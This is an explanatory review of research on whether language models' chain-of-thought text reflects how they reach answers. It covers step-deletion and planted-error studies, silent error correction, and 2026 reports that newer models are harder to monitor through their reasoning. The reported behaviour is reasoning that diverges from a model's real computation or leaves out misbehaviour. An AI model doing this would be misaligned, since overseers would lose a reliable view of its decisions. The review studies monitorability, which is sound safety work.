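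The FLAN-T5 models show no particular trend on their own, but some of their scores look wrong. On ARC Easy with the original order, the models with 77 million, 2.85 billion and 11.3 billion parameters have the same accuracy and S to two decimal places. Their accuracy with reasoning is 25.84%, about what guessing would give, yet the 2.85-billion-parameter model scored 60% on the harder ARC Challenge. The smallest model's results may have ended up in the rows for the larger ones, so the lack of a trend is weak evidence about the effect of model size.

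Bentham and colleagues also repeated the addition test, using only Llama 2, with 2,000 problems for each combination of length and digits. They expected reliance on the text to peak at a smaller model size for two-digit sums than for the harder three-digit ones, but it peaked at 13 billion parameters for both. With only three sizes, they could easily have missed a difference. The result doesn't contradict the 2023 finding that a model of fixed size relies less on its text for easier sums, since that finding concerns the level of reliance, not the size at which it peaks.

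### Correcting for a favourite letter

The smallest Pythia models give the same answer with and without reasoning almost every time because they tend to choose the same letter whatever the question. In TruthfulQA's original order, the correct answer is always A, so a model's accuracy is the share of questions on which it picks A. The 70-million-parameter model picked A on 100% of questions without reasoning and 98% with it. Its S was therefore 98%, even though its answers may not have depended on the questions or on its own reasoning text.

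A bias toward one answer letter can also make reliance look too high. The 1-billion-parameter model picked A on 10% of questions without reasoning and on 61% with it, and its S was only 14%. Its letter bias evidently differed between the two prompts. The test would count the resulting answer changes as an effect of the reasoning, even if the content of the reasoning had no effect.

Bentham and colleagues tried to correct for letter bias by dividing S by a second rate. They asked the model each question twice without reasoning, shuffling the options in between:

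- N = questions on which it picks the same letter both times ÷ all questions
- normalised score = S / N

Three imaginary models show how this works with four options:

| Model | S | N | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Guesses at random | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Always picks the right answer | 1.00 | 0.25 | 4.00 |

The always-right model picks the correct option wherever it moves, and a random shuffle leaves that option at its original letter a quarter of the time, so N is 0.25 and the score is 4. Unlike S, the corrected score is the same for the two ignorant models. But the correction also quadruples the accurate model's score while leaving that of the model that always picks A unchanged. The small models' scores, which Bentham and colleagues describe as low after normalisation, are low only compared with the scores of better models.

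A normalised score therefore isn't a percentage, and its maximum depends on the number of answer options. With five options, as in AQuA, a model that always answers correctly would score 5.

### The correlation with accuracy

Before normalisation, Bentham and colleagues found almost no linear relationship between S and accuracy, with an R² of 0.025. (R² is the share of the variation in one quantity explained by a straight-line fit to the other.) After normalisation, R² was 0.74. They warned that the measure may therefore mostly reflect accuracy.

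Some of that correlation comes from the division. Suppose a model knows the answers to some four-option questions and picks A on the rest. Let k be the share it knows and a its accuracy without reasoning, with A correct on a quarter of the questions it doesn't know:

- a = k + (1 − k) / 4
- N = k / 4 + (1 − k)
- so N = 1.25 − a

For a model like this, N falls linearly as accuracy rises. Even if every model had the same S, dividing by N would give more accurate models higher scores.

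On ARC Easy, normalising moves the largest Llama 2 model's score from slightly below the smallest Pythia model's to far above it. In the shuffled run, S was 99.4% for Pythia and 91.1% for Llama, and their accuracies without reasoning were 25.6% and 93.1%. Bentham and colleagues plotted N but didn't list its values, so these have to be estimated. The formula gives 0.99 for Pythia and 0.32 for Llama, though Llama's N would be nearer 0.25 if it guessed at random on the questions it didn't know. Pythia's normalised score is then about 1.0 and Llama's is between 2.9 and 3.6.

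The division is only part of the explanation. In another test, Bentham and colleagues changed the order of the options between the runs with and without reasoning, then counted how often the model chose the same answer, regardless of its letter. On this test, a model that always picks A gives the same answer only about a quarter of the time. The measure involves no division, yet its R² with accuracy was even higher, at 0.862.

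The Llama 2 scores suggest the same thing. Across the three models and eight tasks in the shuffled run, the R² between raw S and accuracy with reasoning is about 0.87. The near-zero R² for all the models together is probably due largely to the small Pythia models, which have chance accuracy and near-perfect agreement.

Some correlation is unavoidable even without letter bias, because two sets of mostly correct answers must mostly agree. In the test with different orders, the largest Llama 2 model scored 91.6% on ARC Easy without reasoning and 91.1% with it. Two students with those marks, whose mistakes had nothing to do with each other, would give the same answer about 84% of the time:

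- 0.916 × 0.911 + (0.084 × 0.089) / 3 ≈ 0.84

The last term covers questions on which both are wrong and happen to choose the same wrong option out of three. The model's actual rate was 89%. Two students who guessed every answer would agree 25% of the time, the same rate as the smallest Pythia model. So most of the difference between these two models follows from their accuracy, whatever role the reasoning played. S still measures how often the text changes the answer, but a difference in S between two models isn't evidence that one describes its reasoning more accurately.

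### Less faithful, or less in need of the text

The size trend could mean that larger models give worse accounts of how they reach their answers, or that more questions are easy for them, so they need to write less down. Bentham and colleagues object to treating a more accurate model as automatically less faithful. They suggest that capable models may already store in their parameters information that smaller models have to write out.

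The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) defends the second reading in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, arguing that unused reasoning isn't necessarily false. As in the earlier example of the 10-dollar total, the model may work out the answer to an easy question before it writes anything, and its text can still accurately describe that work.

The post illustrates this with an imaginary psychology experiment. The experimenter asks you which language is most common in Paris, then uses a machine to control your voice. The machine makes you say that Paris is in France and that everyone in France speaks Italian, then releases you just before the last word, which is your answer. If you say "French", you are right, but the experimenter marks you as unfaithful because you didn't follow "your" reasoning. nostalgebraist argues that larger models are in this position more often because they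 find more questions this easy.

The Paris example fits the adding-mistakes test better than the size study, which compared answers with and without the model's own reasoning and added no false statements. The transcript argument does apply to the size study, and it is correct, since S can be high even when every line of the text is true.

The best reply is that reasoning the model doesn't use can be unfaithful in more ways, which is the reason Lanham and colleagues gave for measuring reliance. A wrong intermediate result will often spoil the answer if the model needs that result from its text, but a model that doesn't need the text can write a wrong or invented step and still answer correctly.

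nostalgebraist's own case for reading the text also depends on need. The post argues that when a calculation takes too many successive steps for one pass through the network, the intermediate results have to go through the written tokens, where people can read them. This is a good reason to trust reasoning on hard problems, though the possibility of hidden codes remains. On a question that the model can answer in one pass, nothing has to go through the text, so the argument gives no support there. If larger models can answer more questions this way, the text is a less dependable guide on more questions, even if none of it has become less true.

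A model may need its chain of thought and still produce text that isn't readable. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tested four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families. It defines several levels of necessity and, using interventions, reports monitoring failures at three of them. Necessity is therefore a reason to trust the text more, but it doesn't guarantee that the text is reliable.

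S can't be used to choose between the two readings, because both predict that it rises with model size on a fixed set of questions. A better comparison would use questions that both models can answer unaided and test which model follows a planted mistake. That would at least separate reliance from unaided ability, although a model might ignore the mistake because it already knows the right answer. We would still need other evidence to tell whether the text is accurate.

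### Reasoning without written steps in 2026

Recent work more directly measures what models can do without written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies how training and design affect no-CoT capability (how well a model solves problems without writing out its steps) and how far a model can control the content of its chain of thought. The researchers use both as proxies for monitorability, which is how well an observer can identify properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm.

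They found that no-CoT capability improves as the perplexity of the base model (the pretrained network before fine-tuning) falls. Perplexity measures how badly the base model predicts text:

- perplexity = exp(−average of ln p), where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes perplexity as a common measure of progress across AI developers. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, and raising that probability to 1/4 would lower the perplexity to 4.

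This helps explain why a parameter count such as 13 billion doesn't carry over from one family to another. Models of the same size can differ greatly in how well they predict text, depending on their data, training and design. If models rely less on their chain of thought because they can answer well without it, a well-trained 7-billion-parameter model may already be past the point that an older series reached at 13 billion. That would fit the Llama 2 results, though no one has shown that it explains them.

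OpenAI found that some changes to a network's architecture also improve reasoning without written steps. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence on perplexity and cites OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as a possible example of this architectural effect. The model is reportedly a looped transformer, which runs text through the same layers repeatedly and can therefore do more successive steps before it writes a token. Its system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), reports that its chain of thought contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports, from pre-release tests, that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

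These findings strongly support the claim that better models need written reasoning less on problems of a given difficulty, but they are weaker evidence that the reasoning these models do write has become less accurate. OpenAI describes both of its measures as imperfect proxies, and no-CoT capability is close to what the 2023 study recorded as accuracy without reasoning. A model can get better at solving problems without written reasoning and still need it on harder ones, so its reliance may stay high if the tasks get harder as fast as the model improves.

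OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, also supports a modified form of the advice to choose a smaller model. It found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and be easier to monitor. The 2023 comparison could not include this option because its models wrote only a few sentences before answering.

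## Deleting one reasoning step at a time in 16 models (2026)

In *When AI Shows Its Work, Is It Actually Working?*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) delete one sentence of the chain of thought at a time to see which parts a model relied on. The size comparison couldn't show this because it removed the whole chain at once. Basu and Chakraborty's method needs only a model's application programming interface (API), the service through which customers send it text and receive replies. This let them test 16 models, including commercial ones with private weights, for about 1 to 2 dollars per model and task.

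The six tasks include SST-2 (deciding whether a film review is positive or negative), GSM8K (maths problems), AG News (sorting news articles into four topics) and MedQA (medical exam questions). Most results are based on several hundred examples, and not every model did every task.

### Deletion, single steps and shuffling

The model first answers a question with step-by-step reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty split this text into sentences, drop any shorter than 15 characters, and skip the example if fewer than two remain. For a chain of n steps, they then send 2n + 3 new requests:

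- In n requests, the model sees every step except one. Necessity is the share of steps whose deletion changes the answer.
- In n requests, it sees a single step. Sufficiency is the share of steps that recover the original answer.
- In three requests, it sees all the steps in random order. The shuffle rate is the share of these that change the answer.

They expect a model that really works through its steps to have high necessity and low sufficiency, and they combine the two:

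- score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

Suppose a chain has six steps. Two of the six single-step deletions change the answer, and one step is enough by itself to recover it. The score is the share of deletions that change the answer (2/6) times the share of steps that don't recover it alone (5/6), or about 0.28.

In one GSM8K problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at 2 dollars each, earning 18 dollars. When Basu and Chakraborty deleted the subtraction from the reasoning of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, it answered 32 dollars, the price of all 16 eggs. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote two steps for the same problem, and it still answered 18 dollars when they deleted either one.

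### Large differences between models

Necessity varied enormously, in percent:

| Model | Sentiment (SST-2) | Mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 88 | 88 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 40 | 91 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1 | 28.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 8.8 |

Basu and Chakraborty attribute the high figures to reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards the model for reasoning that ends in a correct answer. They contrast o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with GPT-5.4, which they treat as a general-purpose model without hidden reasoning. But OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, lists GPT-5.4 as a reasoning model too. The researchers may have switched reasoning off, which the API allows for some models, but GPT-5.4 would still have had reasoning training.

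They also asked each model for a direct answer on 100 examples per task and compared its accuracy with and without reasoning. This gives three categories:

| Category | Accuracy gain from reasoning | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | more than 20 points | more than 20% |
| Scaffolding | more than 20 points | 20% or less |
| Decorative | 20 points or less | 20% or less |

A model with a small accuracy gain from reasoning and high necessity fits none of the categories. DeepSeek-V3.2 counts as decorative on sentiment, where reasoning lowered its accuracy by 1 point. Kimi-K2.5 counts as scaffolding on mathematics, where reasoning raised its accuracy by 94 points but deleting a step changed the answer only about 1% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty say that in the scaffolding category, the reasoning text helps the model answer correctly but doesn't describe how it reaches the answer.

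### Redundant steps

That conclusion doesn't follow from low necessity. Suppose a model can't reliably multiply 17 by 24 without writing anything down. It writes two steps:

1. 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 = 408.
2. Check: 24 × 10 + 24 × 7 = 408.

Compare it with a model that can do the multiplication unaided and ignores its own text:

| Steps shown | Model that needs the text | Model that ignores the text |
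|---|---|---|
| Both | 408 | 408 |
| Only the first | 408 | 408 |
| Only the second | 408 | 408 |
| Neither | 398 | 408 |

Both models have a necessity of 0, a sufficiency of 100% and a combined score of 0. They differ only in the last row, which none of the three step tests uses. The comparison with direct answers does use that row, and it would put the first model in the scaffolding category, even though the text describes exactly how that model got 408.

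Real chains often repeat themselves like this. On the duck problem, DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 18 dollars in its fourth step and then restated it in three more. Deleting any one of the seven steps still leaves 18 in the text.

Sufficiency is meant to address this problem. Basu and Chakraborty argue that if each step alone recovers the answer, the model isn't combining information across steps. That is true of the multiplication example, but the model still relies on what it wrote. Sufficiency also adds almost nothing in a two-step chain, because deleting one step leaves only the other, so the two tests differ only in the wording of the request. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged only 2.8 steps on GSM8K.

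They have a second reply. If a model has k separate routes to an answer, each enough by itself, they reason that deleting a step can disrupt at most one route in k, so necessity can't exceed 1/k. From GPT-5.4's 0.1% on sentiment, they conclude that redundancy would require at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd. But the inequality runs the other way:

- necessity ≤ 1/k, so k ≤ 1/0.001 = 1,000

This is at most 1,000 routes, and two would be enough. In the multiplication example, k is 2 and necessity is 0, because the answer stays the same as long as either route is intact.

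A better test weakens the other steps first. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, distinguish "and" steps, which determine the answer jointly with earlier ones, from "or" steps, which support an answer that the earlier ones already support. They slightly change the numbers in a step, once with the earlier steps intact and once with those altered too. If s is the step, C the earlier steps, and a prime marks an altered version, then:

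- score = ½ × ( |P(a | C, s) − P(a | C, s′)| + |P(a | C′, s) − P(a | C′, s′)| )

Here P is the probability of the original answer a when the model has to answer immediately after the step. In the multiplication example, with the first step intact, the probability of 408 might be 0.95 whether or not the check is altered, so the first difference is 0. With the first step altered, the probability might be 0.85 with a correct check and 0.05 with an altered one, so the second difference is 0.80. The check's score is then 0.40, whereas the deletion test would give it 0.

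Even on this measure, most steps matter little. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME, a difficult American maths competition, the average score was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. A purely redundant step can't score above 0.5, because its first difference is zero, so the figure Zhao and colleagues emphasise, the 2.3% of steps scoring above 0.7, excludes all such steps. The 6.4% figure is fairer to them, and its low value suggests that redundancy with earlier steps doesn't explain most of the unused text.

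### What the model sees after an edit

Every follow-up request in the sentiment task repeats the full review. This includes the single-step test, where the review comes right after an instruction to answer based only on the given step. GPT-5.4 classified 96.6% of the reviews correctly in the main run, so its sufficiency of 98.2% may only reflect its ability to classify a review without using the step. A useful control would send the same request without a step, measure how often the model still gives its original answer, and subtract that rate from the sufficiency score.

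Repeating the question also lowers necessity, because the model can solve the problem again or restore the deleted step. The remaining text often states the answer, too. The 15-character limit removes a bare "Answer: B" but keeps a sentence that names the most likely diagnosis, and the model can copy that sentence's conclusion whichever other step is deleted.

According to OpenAI, its reasoning models produce reasoning tokens that the API doesn't show, so the test doesn't reach the main reasoning of a model like o4-mini. Basu and Chakraborty can edit only the explanation that o4-mini writes afterwards, and the model can produce new hidden reasoning before it answers each edited version. This should make its answers more stable, so a necessity of 88% is surprising.

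### o4-mini's impossible-looking sufficiency

On sentiment, o4-mini's sufficiency was 1.6%. With only two possible answers, a model guessing at random would match its original answer about half the time. If all of o4-mini's answers were readable, it would have to have picked the opposite sentiment in 98.4% of cases, which it could hardly do without information about the original answer.

The shuffle rate is just as odd. o4-mini's answer changed in 91% of shuffle trials, although shuffling removes no information.

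Blank or unreadable replies would explain both figures. Basu and Chakraborty extract the answer with a program that takes the last sentiment word in the reply, or the last number for GSM8K. They give no rule for replies that contain neither. By their formulas, a blank differs from the original answer, so it counts as a change in the deletion test and as a failure to recover the answer in the single-step test. A model that returned only blanks after its first answer would have a necessity of 100%, a sufficiency of 0% and a perfect combined score of 1.

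We can estimate how many blanks this would take. Let r be the share of readable replies and m the share of those that match the original answer, with m at least 0.5 because guessing achieves that:

- single steps: r × m = 0.016, so r is at most 0.032
- deletions: r × m = 0.12, so r is at most 0.24

At least 97% of the single-step replies and 76% of the deletion replies would have to be unreadable.

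Hidden reasoning is a possible cause. OpenAI warns that hidden tokens count towards the limit on a reply's length, and that a model can use up the limit before it writes anything visible. A user reported this on OpenAI's developer forum in a thread titled *O4-mini returns empty response because reasoning token used all the completion token*. Basu and Chakraborty set a limit for o4-mini but don't say what it was. A low limit would be a natural choice for a one-word answer.

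There are two other possible explanations. When told to judge from only one step, o4-mini may have replied that it couldn't tell. The content filter on Azure, the Microsoft service the researchers used to run the model, may also have blocked some sentiment replies. They moved a different o4-mini experiment from sentiment to mathematics to avoid that filter. Neither possibility explains the 88% on mathematics very well. The token limit explanation also has a problem, because o4-mini's necessity on MedQA was close to GPT-5.4's, and medical questions shouldn't need less hidden reasoning than film reviews.

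The researchers offer the raw replies on request, and counting the blank ones would resolve much of the uncertainty. Without that count, o4-mini's 88% is poor evidence that the model relies on its written steps. Blank replies can't explain GPT-5.4's 0.1%, since under the printed formula they could only have raised it, but the repeated review makes that figure hard to interpret.

### Other signs of reading errors

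Basu and Chakraborty found and corrected one error of this kind. Their first program for AG News looked for the topic names in a fixed order, starting with "world", and picked up stray uses of the word in long replies. Correcting it changed Claude Opus 4.6's results completely, and several uncorrected results look like the faulty version (all in percent):

| Model | Task | Accuracy | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
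| Claude Opus 4.6, first program | AG News | 27 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, corrected | AG News | 86.3 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AG News | 35.6 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MedQA | 41.6 | 64.6 |
| Nemotron-Ultra | MedQA | 26.2 | 73.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | AG News | 80.4 | 83.1 |

An accuracy of 36% at sorting news articles into four topics is implausibly low for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model in 2025. The program probably misread many of its replies, and if it did so inconsistently, it would have recorded changes in the answer that never happened. The last row shows that high necessity doesn't always come with low accuracy, but the program may still have misread the follow-up replies there, which affect necessity but not accuracy.

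The same problem affects Kimi-K2.5's 94-point gain. Its accuracy on GSM8K was 95.6% with reasoning, so it must have been about 2% without. On the two-way sentiment task, its accuracy without reasoning was between 0 and 3%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Many of its answers without reasoning were probably missing or unreadable. If so, the true gain on mathematics is smaller, perhaps much smaller. The model's low necessity is more reliable, but its classification as scaffolding depends on both the gain and the necessity.

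### Removing sets of steps

Deleting several steps together can detect reliance that single deletions miss. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) defines a minimal core as a smallest set of steps that preserves the model's prediction. In the multiplication example, either step alone would be a minimal core if deleting both changed the prediction.

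Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, search for similar sets in five open models on hard maths problems. Their design avoids several weaknesses of the single-deletion test:

- They keep only problems that the model gets wrong without reasoning in at least four of five attempts.
- They take out "shortcut" steps that give away the answer alone.
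- They cut off everything after the point where the reasoning already supports the answer, such as later checks.
- They sample five answers for each shortened chain and require at least four to be correct.

Nikankin and colleagues then removed steps one after another, without putting earlier ones back. When they used the network's internal activity to choose the order of removal, the remaining core averaged 18% to 31% of the steps, depending on the model and dataset. The models usually failed these problems without any reasoning. The researchers also note that editing one step alone is often not enough to show an effect. Some steps remain in a core only because the shortened text also had to stay fairly probable for the model, not because the answer needs them.

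*ICE* (2026), an earlier paper by Basu and Chakraborty, computes the same combined score by deleting or keeping random groups containing a fifth of the steps. In a chain of ten steps, each group has two, so the test could expose two steps that are redundant with each other. But a fifth of a four-step chain rounds down to zero, so this version would need changing for short chains such as Claude's on GSM8K.

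Another approach replaces a step and lets the model rewrite the rest. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) averages the results of several such continuations and drops steps that turn out not to matter. In one setting, this shortened GSM8K chains from 8.1 steps to 2.0 while accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. The procedure used the correct answers, so the rise in accuracy isn't evidence that shorter reasoning is better in general.

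Averaging reduces the effect of chance, but a model that rewrites its reasoning after a deletion can recover from it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of a logical expression that a strong model evaluates correctly whichever step it restarts from. Every step then looks unnecessary, even if the model uses each one when it is present.

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) also deleted single steps, and their results conflict most sharply with Basu and Chakraborty's. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, they took correct reasoning, deleted one step, and made the model answer immediately. At most 8.9% of steps were critical in any setting, and none were critical for DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K. Basu and Chakraborty report 91% to 93% on the same problems for two smaller models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's output.

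The two studies tested different models, but the difference in method probably explains much of the tenfold gap between their results. Zhai and colleagues put the shortened text back into the model's own reasoning and ended the reasoning there, so the model had to answer next. Basu and Chakraborty pasted the text into a new request, where a reasoning model can start thinking again and may reach its token limit before it answers.

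Zhai and colleagues also ran an early-answering test. Between 61% and 93% of the steps could be cut, and in six of eight settings the first step alone was enough for at least half the chains. Their measure always keeps at least one step, so on easy problems it can't show whether the model needed any reasoning steps.

In *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, Saffarini reports a very different result for eleven frontier models. He planted three kinds of error as well as deleting steps, and found that the reasoning failed to influence the answer in only about a fifth of trials. Lanham and colleagues also got higher scores with planted mistakes than with missing text, so Saffarini's result doesn't necessarily mean that these models rely more on their reasoning.

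## Edits to models that repair their own reasoning

The effect of a planted mistake is harder to interpret when the model checks its own work. If a researcher changes a number in the reasoning and the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the text, or it may have used the text to find and fix the error. A flip rate counts both cases as no reliance on the reasoning.

The problem is worst with reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before a separate reply. These chains often contain checks and changes of direction, many starting with "Wait".

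### Ignored or corrected

Jia and Mu corrupt one reasoning step, make the tested model continue from there, and use a language model to sort the continuations into three groups. In silent bypass, the tested model carries on correctly without mentioning the error. In self-correction, it points out the error and recovers. In error propagation, it follows the error to a wrong answer. For Gemma-2-9B-IT on GSM8K, 94.5% of continuations were silent bypass and 1.6% were self-correction. On MMLU, 41.5% were silent bypass and 36.3% were self-correction.

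Whether the judge labels a continuation as bypass or self-correction depends heavily on its instructions. Jia and Mu tried four versions of the instructions on the 15,336 continuations without error propagation, and the share labelled as bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. By contrast, two human annotators gave the same label to 97.4% of a sample of 500. They labelled as bypass many continuations that the judge had labelled as self-correction, so Gemma's true rate of self-correction on MMLU is probably lower than 36.3%.

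Error propagation is easier to identify because the final answer is wrong. Here are its rates for three models, in percent:

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 3.9 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.4 | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1 | 2.7 | 16.8 |

The first two models followed errors more often on tasks that were harder for them, even when the type of error stayed the same. The GSM8K edits changed a number or an operation, and the same kind of edit led Gemma to a wrong answer in 64.5% of cases on the multi-step arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The BIG-Bench Hard rates in the table are probably too high, because the program that read the answers sometimes marked correct ones as wrong. In a random sample of Gemma's continuations, the annotators found error propagation in 24%, compared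 with 44% under the original labels.

The third model, which was trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, rarely followed the errors. Jia and Mu suggest that its training gave it a habit of checking. But they placed the errors in the explanation that the model writes after its main reasoning. If that reasoning was still in the context, the model could have copied the right answer from it.

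### Corrections that never reach the text

A model can also leave an error uncorrected in its written reasoning and still give the right answer. Barez and colleagues call this silent error correction and count it as unfaithful, because some of the computation behind the answer must have happened outside the written steps.

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write reasoning with a deliberate arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, and let four reasoning models continue from it. In one case, the model repeated the error in its reasoning and reached a total of 20 dollars, but its final reply gave the correct 18.

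Three of the models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning that they were trained on its output. On GSM8K problems, they reached a wrong conclusion in their reasoning but then gave the right answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They corrected the error within the reasoning in less than 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B corrected the error within its reasoning in 42.7% of cases and gave the right answer after a wrong conclusion in 20.1%.

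Phan and colleagues tested whether the models had memorised the answers by using newly written problems, and the pattern persisted. To test whether the models had ignored their reasoning and solved the question again, the researchers tried hiding the question and making the reply begin with "Based on my thinking above". The pattern persisted in both cases. However, hiding the question doesn't rule out a fresh calculation, because the reasoning usually repeats the numbers needed for one. The models' internal activity provides better evidence that they detect errors. The researchers found a direction in this activity that distinguished recoveries from ordinary runs. Pushing the activity along this direction made the models better at finding mistakes in other tests, and pushing it the opposite way made them worse.

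Models seem to repair planted errors much more often than their own. Without any planted error, the 8-billion-parameter distilled model reached a wrong conclusion in its reasoning on 17.5% of GSM8K problems. It still gave the right answer in about one in nine of those cases, or 1.9% of all problems. This is probably because planted errors are mostly in problems the model can solve, while its own errors are mostly in problems it can't. A high recovery rate in a perturbation test is therefore poor evidence that a model will catch its own mistakes.

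### Scoring a correction as faithful

In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) proposed a score that gives credit for corrections. They divide a reasoning model's output into the thinking draft, which is its long chain of thought, and the answer stage, where the model writes a reply and may explain it. They test separately whether the draft's conclusion depends on its earlier steps and whether the final answer depends on the draft.

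To test the steps within a draft, researchers insert a false restatement of the answer options and let the model finish the draft. One version of the restatement moves every option to a different letter. The other changes the option the draft originally chose so that it is no longer correct. Each version is written in two styles and inserted at three positions, which makes 12 tests per draft.

Suppose the options are A) 9%, B) 19%, C) 39% and D) 59%, and the original draft chose B. The inserted step lists them as A) 19%, B) 39%, C) 59% and D) 9%. A model that accepts this list should now choose A, and a model that rejects it should stay with B:

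| What the model writes next | Conclusion | Flip | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects the new list | B | no | 1 |
| Rejects the new list | A | yes | 0 |
| Doesn't reject the new list | A | yes | 1 |
| Doesn't reject the new list | B | no | 0 |

The first and last rows have the same unchanged answer but opposite scores. The text in the first row includes the reason the answer stayed the same. In the last row, the model returned to the original list with no mention of this in the text, as the reasoning model QwQ-32B did in one of the published examples.

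Xiong and colleagues tested six models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and on 88 questions about global facts from MMLU. The main results use drafts written by two other models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, so that all six models were given the same text. Average scores ranged from 46% to 58% on GPQA and from 49% to 68% on MMLU, and larger models generally scored higher. Scores were usually higher when a model openly corrected the inserted step than when it didn't.

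The style of the insertion also mattered. QwQ-32B scored 40% on GPQA when the relettered list began "Let me check the options again", and 69% when the list was presented as a change of direction. Xiong and colleagues suggest that such changes renew the model's attention. But those insertions began "Wait, a reliable external correction has just come in", so part of the effect may come from the claim of authority.

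A low score is also hard to interpret because the prompt still contains the true options. A model that rereads them and drops the false list is behaving sensibly, and it loses the point only because it doesn't mention the correction. Some conclusions may change by chance, as in the 2023 mistake test, especially when a model continues another model's draft.

### From the draft to the answer

Xiong and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on the draft by changing the draft's ending. They either added a bare statement that a wrong option was correct or had GPT-4o-mini write a plausible argument for it. The consistency rate is the share of final answers that match this new conclusion. The draft reliance rate is the share of cases in which the model gives the same answer whether it writes an explanation first or answers immediately.

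The table shows the average score for inserted steps and the consistency rate, in percent. R1 marks models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Inserted steps, GPQA | Inserted steps, MMLU | Consistency, GPQA | Consistency, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, 7B | 45.5 | 57.2 | 39.7 | 78.3 |
| R1, 8B | 46.1 | 49.2 | 43.5 | 57.3 |
| R1, 14B | 55.0 | 64.8 | 46.4 | 64.6 |
| R1, 32B | 57.8 | 68.0 | 40.8 | 81.8 |
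| QwQ-32B | 58.1 | 65.6 | 19.5 | 13.4 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 55.9 | 68.2 | 29.9 | 49.6 |

Skywork-OR1 is the 32-billion-parameter R1 model after further reinforcement learning, so comparing the two gives fairly clean evidence of that training's effects. The training barely changed the score for inserted steps, but it lowered consistency by 11 points on GPQA and by 32 on MMLU.

The name "draft reliance" is misleading, because a model that ignored the draft and solved every question itself would score 100% if it gave the same answers with and without an explanation. QwQ-32B has the highest draft reliance on GPQA, at 84%, and the lowest consistency. Its answer usually stayed the same when it gave an explanation, but rarely matched the planted answer.

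An answer may still depend on the draft when consistency is low, because the edit changes only the ending and the reasoning before it may still support the original option. When QwQ-32B had to answer GPQA questions immediately after a bare false conclusion, it gave the planted answer only 12% of the time. It may have been relying on the rest of the draft. A fairer test would also change the argument that led to the original conclusion.

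Xiong and colleagues accept that departing from a draft can improve accuracy. They care about consistency because someone who monitors or edits a draft needs to know whether the answer will follow it. Their results are more useful for judging this than for measuring how much the model used its reasoning.

### Seven disturbances in nine models

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested recovery on a much larger scale. They used nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and each continued its own reasoning after the edit. There were seven kinds of edit:

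- harmless: a correct step by another model, or a paraphrase of all the reasoning so far
- noise: random characters, or a paragraph from Wikipedia
- misleading: a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, or the start of reasoning about an unrelated topic

They made the edits at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through the reasoning, and sampled eight continuations each time. A model counted as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight were correct. Nearly all the models had close to perfect scores on most edits, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model was the weakest. On logic problems, QwQ-32B was still 99.1% accurate after five successive wrong steps, each followed by a paragraph of the model's own reasoning. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 63.4% after one wrong step to 45.6% after five.

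Every model had already solved all of these problems, so a wrong answer after an edit is probably due to the edit, but the models were also able to work out the answer again. They would probably recover less often on problems they could only just solve, as Gemma did in Jia and Mu's harder tasks.

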